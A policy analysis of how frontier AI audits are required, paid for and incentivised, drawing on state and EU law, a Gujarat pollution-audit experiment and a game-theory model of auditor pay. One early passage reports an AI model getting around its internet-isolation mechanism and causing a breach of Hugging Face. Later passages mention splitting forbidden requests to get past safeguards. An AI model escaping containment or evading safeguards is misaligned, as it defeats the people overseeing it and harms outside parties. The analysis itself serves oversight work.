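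The pledge's effect also depends on what the companies would have done without it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. Their compliance on those practices is therefore little evidence that the pledge changed their behavior. The accord may still help stop companies from dropping these practices when money or time runs short.

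Existing controls had not always worked either. OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. The model was behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Duball summarises a later New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the breach. An internal team can't do much if managers are free to overrule it. The accord's board committee is meant to help by giving the team someone above management to report to, though the directors may share the managers' interest in launching on time.

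### The audit requirement in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law requires frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. (The coalition campaigns for such laws and offered suggestions on the wording of this one.)

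The audit is one of several duties. Each developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack and governs itself. Before deploying a new or modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. It must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments.

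The law sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing audit results. Publication exposes developers that have skipped their audits and lets customers compare companies' results. If a flawed model later enables an attack, investigators can use the retained results to check whether the auditor missed the problem or reported it and was ignored. The access rules matter most when the published version leaves something out.

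The transparency report also gives the auditor a dated public statement to test. If the report describes the safeguard against cyberattacks as reliable, but internal bug reports show that the engineers knew how to defeat it, the company can't deny having made that claim.

An annual audit is a slow check on an industry that releases models every few months. If a developer launches at a random point in the year, an average of six months will pass before the next audit. The developer in the imaginary case wanted only a one-month lead over its rival, so by then it would already have benefited from that lead. The audit can still deter the launch, but only if the developer expects to suffer for it afterwards. Annual audits are better for checking things that change slowly, such as whether the safety team can delay a release or whether the company follows its own testing procedures.

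An audit requirement also doesn't by itself oblige a developer to act on the findings, and it needs to define "independent", just as the accord needs to. California and Virginia have begun work on approving auditors. California passed bills in 2026 to develop standards for auditors and create a state register of them, and Virginia is studying licences.

### California's law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and was a model for Illinois, does not require an outside audit. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how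 far outside evaluators were involved.

A developer could apparently comply with the law by disclosing that it used no outside evaluator. That disclosure would look bad, presumably by design, but the law leaves it to customers and investors to penalize the developer. The law also sets no qualifications for evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish some information about new models but do not need a full framework.

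Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies some power to check. It does this because lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they set detailed ones now, but harm may come first if they wait until the evidence is clear. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Singer and colleagues still think California will need to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations and assessments.

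The law can also make voluntary pledges enforceable. A large developer breaks it by failing to publish a framework, failing to follow the one it published, failing to report a serious incident, or making false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company that signed the accord writes "an external auditor will assess our controls every year" into its Californian framework, it becomes legally bound to keep that promise. Unfortunately, this also gives cautious companies a reason to leave the promise out.

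### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attack, and assess and reduce the risks. The act itself allows them to test internally.

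Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to testing by their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant field, technical experience and adequate information security, but not a licence.

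The code exempts companies from external evaluation in two cases. A company can skip it for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the full process. This avoids needless repetition, but the company makes the comparison itself, and the comparison would miss a flaw that nobody has thought to test for. A company can also go without an external evaluator if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exemption may prove important while there are few good evaluators.

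The European code falls between a pledge and a legal duty. A company that doesn't sign it must still obey the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it does, whereas a company that doesn't sign the White House accord has no obligations under it. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still had to obey the AI Act, but it kept more freedom to argue that internal testing was enough.

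The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

### Whether the fines are large enough

California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Multiplying each maximum by the chance of detection gives the most that a developer should expect to pay:

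| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20% detection | At 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | none | none | none |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| EU, company with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $60 million | $150 million |
| EU, company with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $750 million |

The developer in the imaginary case gained a net $50 million by launching with the flaw. A $1 million fine would barely affect that decision, even if California were certain to catch the developer. If the chance of detection were 20%, the state would need to prove 250 violations and win the maximum fine for each for the expected fines to equal the gain. It might not be able to prove even one, because releasing a flawed model breaks the law only if the developer also departs from its framework, conceals something it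 had to disclose or makes a false statement.

The EU fine would be just enough to deter a company with $10 billion in turnover, but not one with $5 billion, whose expected fine would be $30 million. Both comparisons assume the maximum fine. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and may impose much less, which would weaken the deterrent.

Since the maximum European fine rises with turnover, the comparison also works without assuming a company size. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is at most 0.2 × 3% = 0.6% of annual turnover, or about two days' sales. A developer that thinks a month's lead over its rivals is worth more than that still has a financial reason to take the risk. If the chance is 80%, the maximum expected fine rises to nearly nine days' sales. An order to withdraw the model could cost a company that earns a lot in Europe far more than either amount,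 so the Commission's power to issue one may deter developers more than the fine does.

California's fine is better understood as a way to get information published. A developer has little to gain from missing a reporting deadline, and someone will very probably notice, so $1 million may be plenty. The company can then lose much more if customers leave because of what it discloses, and this loss is the *V* in the condition for pledges. The law therefore relies on the same reputational pressure as a pledge, but gives the public more information to judge the company by.

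The same reasoning applies to audit requirements like the one in Illinois. Suppose a state were certain to notice a missing audit and would fine the developer $1 million for it. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so buying one is cheaper than paying the fine. But if a thorough audit would reveal the flaw and force a delay, avoiding that audit is worth at least another $50 million to the developer, far more than the fine. The developer's cheapest option is then to buy an audit that satisfies the law but misses the flaw, so a modest fine can get developers to buy audits without giving them any reason to buy good ones.

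### The case for pledges

Pledges have advantages when nobody is sure what a good law would contain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. If a legislature wrote one test into a statute, companies might still be running it years after better tests existed. The companies behind the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they can change those standards without waiting for a legislature to vote.

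In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters it was "a start".

Pledges can also take effect quickly. The companies had about three months after signing the accord to hire auditors. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until two years later. Some laws take effect sooner. SB 53 did so about three months after California's governor signed it, although legislators had spent much of the year on the bill. It is also quite flexible because it lets companies write their own frameworks.

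As Mascellino notes, the accord says it may make sense to write the measures into law later. If the six companies have by then spent two years working with auditors, legislators will know more about what audits cost and what they find. Companies that already pay for audits may also want their competitors to pay for them.

Earlier promises have a mixed record. In July 2023 President Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, and eight more joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as steps companies could take immediately while the government moved "urgently on regulatory action". Some involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology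 or hold the companies accountable. The new commitments, made three years after the first, did not specify this either. President Trump had rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and there was still no federal audit requirement when the accord was signed. The June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

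The states did better. Several leading developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before California made them compulsory for large companies. Singer and colleagues credit California's law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois. Voluntary practice can therefore lead to law, at least where a legislature wants to act. But a pledge can also help a law's opponents argue that companies are already dealing with the problem. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone checks how well the pledge is working.

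### Companies that do not sign

A voluntary pledge doesn't bind companies that stay out of it, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. The accord's six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, or any Chinese developer. A careless developer could avoid the accord's audits by not signing, though the absence of these companies is not evidence that any of them is careless.

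A signatory can also withdraw. In the race described earlier, a careful firm earned nothing when its rival was careless, so one company's withdrawal can put those that remain at a disadvantage. They may not need to announce that they are withdrawing too. A company could keep its auditor but shorten the contract, or redefine "frontier model" so that its new model does not count.

The binding pledges that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled carried a penalty for cheating and depended on rivals committing too. The accord has neither feature. It doesn't specify what happens to the other signatories' promises if one company abandons its own. Because it doesn't require publication, a company might not learn that a rival had stopped its audits.

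Laws have gaps as well. A developer willing to lose the European market can keep a model out of Europe, and a small company may fall below a revenue threshold while training a dangerous model. An attorney general with few technical staff may never open a case. But a developer can't escape a legal audit requirement by declining to sign, unless it can afford to leave the jurisdiction, and its careful competitors know that the rule applies to that developer too.

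## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor and still let the developer decide which one. Frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Several American proposals would keep it that way. They rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state licenses or approves to check developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them under the FRONTIER Act in Congress, California's failed SB 813, and the models that Virginia is studying and Connecticut is piloting. Most industries with outside audits use this arrangement, called the *auditee-pays model*.

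### How the auditee-pays model bends findings

Suppose the developer with the flawed model needs an audit before its launch and asks five firms for proposals. Four want a month and plan to try splitting forbidden requests into pieces. The fifth offers to finish in a week using a standard list of requests. The developer can pick the fifth firm simply because it is quick and cheap. This is *audit shopping*, and it doesn't require the developer to bribe anyone or mention the flaw. The other four firms notice which proposal won, and next year some of them also offer to finish in a week.

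The contract then sets the scope of the evaluation. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, does the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for a broader endorsement of the system. A report can mislead customers in this way even if every sentence in it is true.

If the auditor finds the flaw anyway, it has to consider next year's contract. Let *M* be the future profit it expects from this client, *r* the extra risk of losing the client if it reports the flaw plainly, *b* the chance that someone later exposes a softened report, and *P* what the auditor would lose if that happened. Softening the report pays when

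*r* × *M* > *b* × *P*.

If a client is worth $1 million to an auditor and an honest report adds a 40% risk of losing that client, honesty costs the auditor $400,000 on average. If a dishonest report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor has a financial incentive to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $8 million. At a 20% chance, that threshold falls to $2 million. A non-profit that takes no fee would instead risk losing access to the developer's future models.

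An auditor can usually soften a finding without lying, for example by calling a flaw an "area for improvement" and moving it from the summary to an appendix. The bias may even be unconscious, as Brundage and colleagues point out, in which case a code of ethics won't do much about it.

The developer can also reward a lenient auditor outside the audit contract, perhaps by hiring the auditor's consulting arm to design next year's safeguards. Economists call this a *side contract*. It can corrupt an audit even when the law fixes the audit fee. If the side contract is for designing safeguards, the auditor may also end up checking controls that its own colleagues built.

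### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different rules make auditors more honest comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its water and air, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

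The plants hired and paid their auditors, though the rules on auditing looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

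The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that were eligible for this kind of audit. Chance determined which 233 plants came under new rules, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
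3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus added nothing to the total fees.

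Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Across all pollutants, the shares of readings within the legal limit were approximately:

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

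The new rules reduced false "compliant" reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of the plants' particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

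The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules than in those under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the overall fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

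The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much. Honest audits made every violation easier to detect, but only the worst polluters expected a penalty large enough to justify the cost of cleaning up. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

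#### Which part of the package worked

There were too few plants to test each reform separately, so the plants received the reforms as a package, and the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also expected the reforms to depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could pocket the extra money. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Randomly assigned auditors would still invent readings if their fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

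When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But all the auditors working under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year might have contributed.

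About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the new rules did nothing about them. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. In response to the study, the regulator adopted random assignment and checks on auditors' accuracy in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

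### Competition, payment and familiarity

Competition normally pushes businesses to give customers what they want, and car owners at an emissions test mostly want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor increased leniency by less than the one before, with some effect up to about the sixth.

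Most of the facilities also repaired cars, so a lenient inspector could hope to be rewarded with future repair work, which Bennett and colleagues value at thousands of dollars a year. New facilities, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and cars in crowded markets may differ from cars elsewhere. But competition increased leniency significantly more for cars built before 1996 than for newer cars. The older cars had a tailpipe test that mechanics could manipulate, for example by testing a cleaner car instead, while the newer cars had a computerised test that was harder to fake. An AI audit that depends on an expert's judgement probably leaves at least as much room for leniency as the tailpipe test did.

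Having more AI auditors could therefore make audits worse if developers still choose among them. A government that wants a larger audit industry would do better to first change how auditors are chosen.

Who pays the auditor matters even when the client has less choice. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions at multinational brands' suppliers, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported an average of 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid, compared with 6.5 when the brand paid, a difference of about 8%. The statistical model compared inspections of the same factory over time. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they didn't base this decision on a factory's violations.

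The 8% difference in the supply-chain study is far smaller than the 80% fall in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. All the supply-chain audits came from a single auditing company, so the study could not measure the effect of factories shopping for a more lenient one. It also had no back-checks to show how many violations the auditors missed. The result suggests that paying the auditor has some influence by itself, but it does not show how much choosing the auditor adds.

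Familiarity had a smaller effect. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported about 4% fewer violations. Teams with a longer-serving auditor, by contrast, found more problems, although the benefit tapered off. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on several industries, lists conditions that make auditors lenient: long relationships, direct payment, competition, the chance to sell other services and poor training.

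An outside auditor may be free of influence from the company it inspects and still do as little work as possible. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones when inspecting its business partners. The brand wanted to know about problems and could supervise its own staff.

### Other ways to choose and pay

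*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A company reviewing itself gets the lowest grade, and a separate organisation that the company pays gets a higher one. The top grade goes to an auditor that has enforceable access rights and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company.

A developer can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can appoint an outside expert itself or order a firm to appoint one. The firm pays either way, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes.

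#### Choosing the auditor

Random assignment prevents companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency no longer wins an auditor business. But the assigned auditor may lack the right skills or need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where learning a client's business is expensive.

One compromise is for the company and the government to share the choice. When the US Justice Department imposed a monitor on a company after misconduct, the company proposed three candidates and the department picked one, according to CCR's (2024) interview with the lawyer Neil Getnick. This makes a bad match less likely, but the company still controls the list and may never propose a firm known for being strict.

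#### Finding the money

In an appendix on alternatives to having the audited company pay, Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, payment by business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry-wide levies, and mixtures of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

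Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a levy of about 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would buy ten of the deeper audits at $1 million each, so running the fund is a bigger obstacle than financing it, especially since the companies will want seats on its board. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution partly with industry money, keeps its research and review committees independent of its sponsors. A levy on capital spending would also need adjusting for developers that rent their computers instead of buying them.

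A government could pay auditors from taxes, so that developers could not threaten to withhold the fee. But audits would then compete with everything else in the budget for funding, and auditors could become afraid to disappoint a government that is eager for a launch.

The supply-chain evidence suggests that auditors report more when buyers pay, but business customers mainly want to know about faults that would hurt them. A thousand companies using the same model would also each prefer that another paid for the audit, so they would need an association or a shared contract to collect the money.

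Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to pay for accurate audits. They can also charge careful companies less, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains how such discounts can turn good safety practices into industry standards. But some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and another insurer described the technology as too much of a "black box". An insurer also has no financial reason to look for harms that its policy excludes. AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory.

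#### Limiting the relationship

Mandatory rotation forces a developer to change auditors after a fixed period. It brings a new perspective and reduces the future profit (*M*) that an auditor risks by reporting a flaw. California's greenhouse-gas rules require companies to change verification firms every six years. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but its audits were still unreliable because plants chose the replacement. Each change also means paying a new team to learn the company's systems. Rotating individual auditors within a firm is cheaper and would address the familiarity that Short and colleagues measured, although the firm would still want to keep the client.

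Cooling-off periods stop people from moving directly between a developer and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, since an auditor hoping for a job at the developer may be as reluctant to offend it as one hoping for another contract. These periods also deprive auditors of scarce expertise, because many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for the companies that build them. A narrower rule could bar former employees only from auditing the company they left.

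Banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit removes the most obvious side contract and stops them from reviewing their own work. American law already restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to companies they audit. For AI, a ban would deprive auditors of income and developers of advice from people who know their systems well. It would also need to cover the auditor's affiliates, or the consulting could move to a sister firm.

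Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and for standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. These measures are relatively cheap. Disclosure lets readers give less weight to a report if the auditor's financial ties make it suspect, but they would still lack a more reliable report.

### Gujarat's lessons for AI audits

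Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe every third-party audit market has the same basic conflict of interest. Frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in the number of companies, the supply of auditors and what an auditor can measure.

With hundreds of plants, an auditor could not know which ones it would get, and no single plant mattered much to its income. With six AI developers and a few auditors, the same parties would deal with each other repeatedly. An auditor assigned to a developer this year might hope for a job or a grant from it next year, and a developer could lobby to keep a strict auditor out of the pool. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in markets with few firms may have more reputation to protect, but add that in the United States reputation has not kept reporting reliably accurate without regulatory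 oversight.

Random back-checks also work less well when each auditor has few clients. A Gujarat team that audited 15 plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, had a 96% chance of being back-checked at least once. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would have a 36% chance. But with only six audits a year, all of them could be back-checked. Even at $1 million each, that would cost $6 million a year, less than the proposed levy would collect from a single large company.

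Finding people to do the work would be harder. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in frontier AI evaluation probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. These organisations also have different specialities. If a lottery sent Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by models, to check biological safeguards, the audit would be independent but poor. Regulators could hold a separate draw for each speciality, but some specialities would have only one or two qualified candidates.

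The biggest difference is probably measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same equipment. Some AI audit results can be reproduced in a similar way. If a developer preserves the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, a second team can send it the same ten thousand requests and count the refusals. But the team can't use a repeat test to check the auditor's judgement that the safety team has enough authority or that a safeguard is good enough.

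Paying auditors for accuracy under the Gujarat formula could even discourage good work. Suppose an auditor discovers that users can get forbidden requests past the model's safeguards by splitting them into pieces, and the back-checker misses this. The formula would count the disagreement as an error and pay the auditor less for better work. A theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite offers a possible solution, in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. A regulator could have a few engineers hide a known weakness in a test copy of the model. This would measure how well auditors find weaknesses of that kind, though perhaps not ones that nobody has imagined.

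Back-checks also work only if the second team can notice what the first one missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* warns that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. Two audit teams that use the same AI tools could have the same problem. If each team misses 20% of flaws, both will miss 4% of flaws when their misses are independent and 12% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

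The paper also covers whether a company could alter the evidence unnoticed. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls only for that day, but the back-checkers took their own samples without warning. An AI auditor often depends on the developer for logs, internal reports and access to the model. The developer could tighten its safeguards for the test and loosen them afterwards, so a useful back-check would need to sample the version that customers are using.

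The case for not letting developers choose their auditors still holds despite these differences, because auditors fear losing work in AI as much as in textiles. However, the 80% improvement is a poor guide to how much AI audits would improve. A sensible trial might have an independent fund choose the auditor from a list of qualified candidates, pay a fixed fee that covers the work, and hire a second team to repeat the measurable tests. Developers could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not choose their own.

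Gujarat's plant owners also had more reason to fear a bad report than the signatories of the White House accord do. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants.

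## How governments can reward careful auditing

If a public fund chooses and pays the auditors, they no longer have a client to please. But a fixed fee doesn't reward an auditor for spending extra time looking for hidden flaws. A government could pay good auditors more if it could recognise them, but a thorough audit and a superficial one may both end in a clean report. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask how a government should pay auditors when it can't easily tell which ones are good.

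Giving every auditor the same extra sum doesn't help, because poor auditors collect it too and still have lower costs. The payment has to depend on something the government can observe. *Bounty pay* (Bova and colleagues' "Adversarial Incentives") rewards an auditor only for unsafe conduct that it catches. *Clawback pay* (their "Vigilant Incentives") goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back from those that missed unsafe conduct. In the model, clawbacks often produce good auditing in the long run, whereas bounties produce none, even though they look like the better bargain because the government pays only for results.

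### What auditors earn

Each auditor first decides how good to be. Being good costs 1 unit more than being poor and lets the auditor catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time. Poor auditors catch nobody. Developers see which kind of auditor they have and then decide how to behave. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their auditor is good. The government offers a reward of 1.2 units per developer. After subtracting the cost of quality, auditors earn:

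| Developers are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Clawback, good auditor | Clawback, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The most important case is the top row, where developers behave well only under a good auditor. A good auditor then has nothing to catch, so under bounties it wins no reward and loses the 1 unit it spent on quality. Under clawbacks it keeps its reward of 1.2 and earns 0.2 after that spending. A poor auditor earns nothing under either scheme, because its developers misbehave but it catches none of them, and it must return any reward it was paid under clawbacks. An auditor that thinks ahead will therefore choose to be good under clawbacks and poor under bounties.

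If developers are unsafe whatever the auditor does, good auditing loses money under both schemes. Bounties bring in 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. Under clawbacks, the good auditor earns 1.2 × 0.6² − 1, or about −0.57. Bova and colleagues don't explain why 0.6 is squared, but it would make sense if the auditor watches two rival developers and keeps its pay only if it catches both.

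Clawbacks therefore work only if good auditing changes what developers do. Whether it does depends on the race between them. In the dilemma zone, where firms choose speed although they would do better if all were safe, a careless firm facing a safe rival earned 0.6 in the earlier example, compared with 0.5 for a safe one. Now suppose both have a good auditor, which slows any careless firm it catches to half the safe speed. The careless firm escapes detection 40% of the time and then earns 0.6 on average. The other 60% of the time it has only one chance in three of winning the race. Its average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.44, so being safe is now better. Against a careless rival, safety also wins, by 0.4 to about 0.25. (The article leaves the speed advantage out of one of these payoffs and prints the two inequalities for the dilemma zone the wrong way round, but neither slip seems to have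 affected its results.)

### The minimum reward

Let *R* be the reward, *C* the extra cost of being a good auditor and *q*ₚ the detection rate of a poor one. Under clawbacks, when developers respond to the auditor's quality, a good auditor earns *R* − *C* more than it would without the cost or the reward. A poor auditor keeps the reward only if it catches both unsafe developers, so it gains *R* × *q*ₚ² on average. Being good pays when *R* − *C* > *R* × *q*ₚ², or

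*R* > *C* / (1 − *q*ₚ²).

If poor auditors catch no unsafe developers, the reward only has to exceed the cost of quality, which is 1 in the model. If they catch 30%, it must exceed about 1.10, and if they catch half, about 1.33. The government then pays a larger reward for a smaller gain in safety, because a good auditor adds less when poor ones are already fairly competent.

No bounty can achieve the same result. As long as developers behave under a good auditor, that auditor has no violations to catch and earns −*C*, however large the bounty. A poor auditor earns *R* × *q*ₚ, the bounty times the chance of catching an unsafe developer, so a larger bounty can make things worse. For example, if *C* is 1 and poor auditors catch 10% of unsafe developers, a bounty of 10 raises their earnings to 1 while the good auditor still earns −1.

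Combining bounties with clawbacks doesn't help either. Bova and colleagues find that making 10% of the reward a bounty slightly weakens the effect of clawbacks, and making 20% a bounty eliminates it. They also warn that rating systems can act as bounties. If the auditors that expose the most unsafe conduct get the highest ratings, and those ratings win future work, auditors again profit only from catching unsafe conduct.

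### How auditors become complacent

Real auditors and developers may not reason this far ahead, so Bova and colleagues also model them as learning by imitation. They assume 50 auditors and 50 developers. Each participant compares earnings with a randomly chosen peer and tends to copy the peer if the peer earns more. Very occasionally, someone tries a different strategy at random, which either dies out or spreads to everyone in their group. Bova and colleagues then calculate how much time the market spends in each combination of auditor and developer behaviour.

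With bounties, the market ends up with poor auditors and, throughout the dilemma zone, unsafe developers. If some auditors become good, developers start to act safely, and auditors have few bounties left to earn. The auditors then stop investing, and unsafe conduct returns.

With clawbacks, good auditors and responsive developers become much more common, but they don't last forever. The market can relapse in four steps:

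1. While all auditors are good, developers that are always safe earn exactly as much as those that are safe only under a good auditor. Unconditional safety can therefore spread by chance.
2. Once developers are always safe, a poor auditor has nothing to miss. It earns 1.2 while a good one earns 0.2, so auditors stop investing in quality.
3. With only poor auditors left, careless developers earn more than safe ones, and unsafe conduct spreads.
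4. Under poor auditors, developers that would respond to a good auditor earn the same as those that wouldn't. If responsive developers happen to spread, good auditing pays again and the market recovers.

Raising the reward cannot stop auditors from becoming careless once every developer is safe. At that point careful and careless auditors both keep the reward, so careless ones always earn more because they avoid the cost of careful auditing. A government needs some other way to tell whether auditors are still checking developers properly.

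### Too much auditing

Bova and colleagues also worry about *over-regulation*, by which they mean slowing developers down when society would benefit from speed. In their calculations, average welfare jumps once the reward passes 1 but falls if the reward becomes too large. With a reward of 1.2, auditors mostly give up where even good auditing can't deter developers, which tends to be where the risk of disaster is low. With a larger reward, auditors keep catching and slowing those developers anyway.

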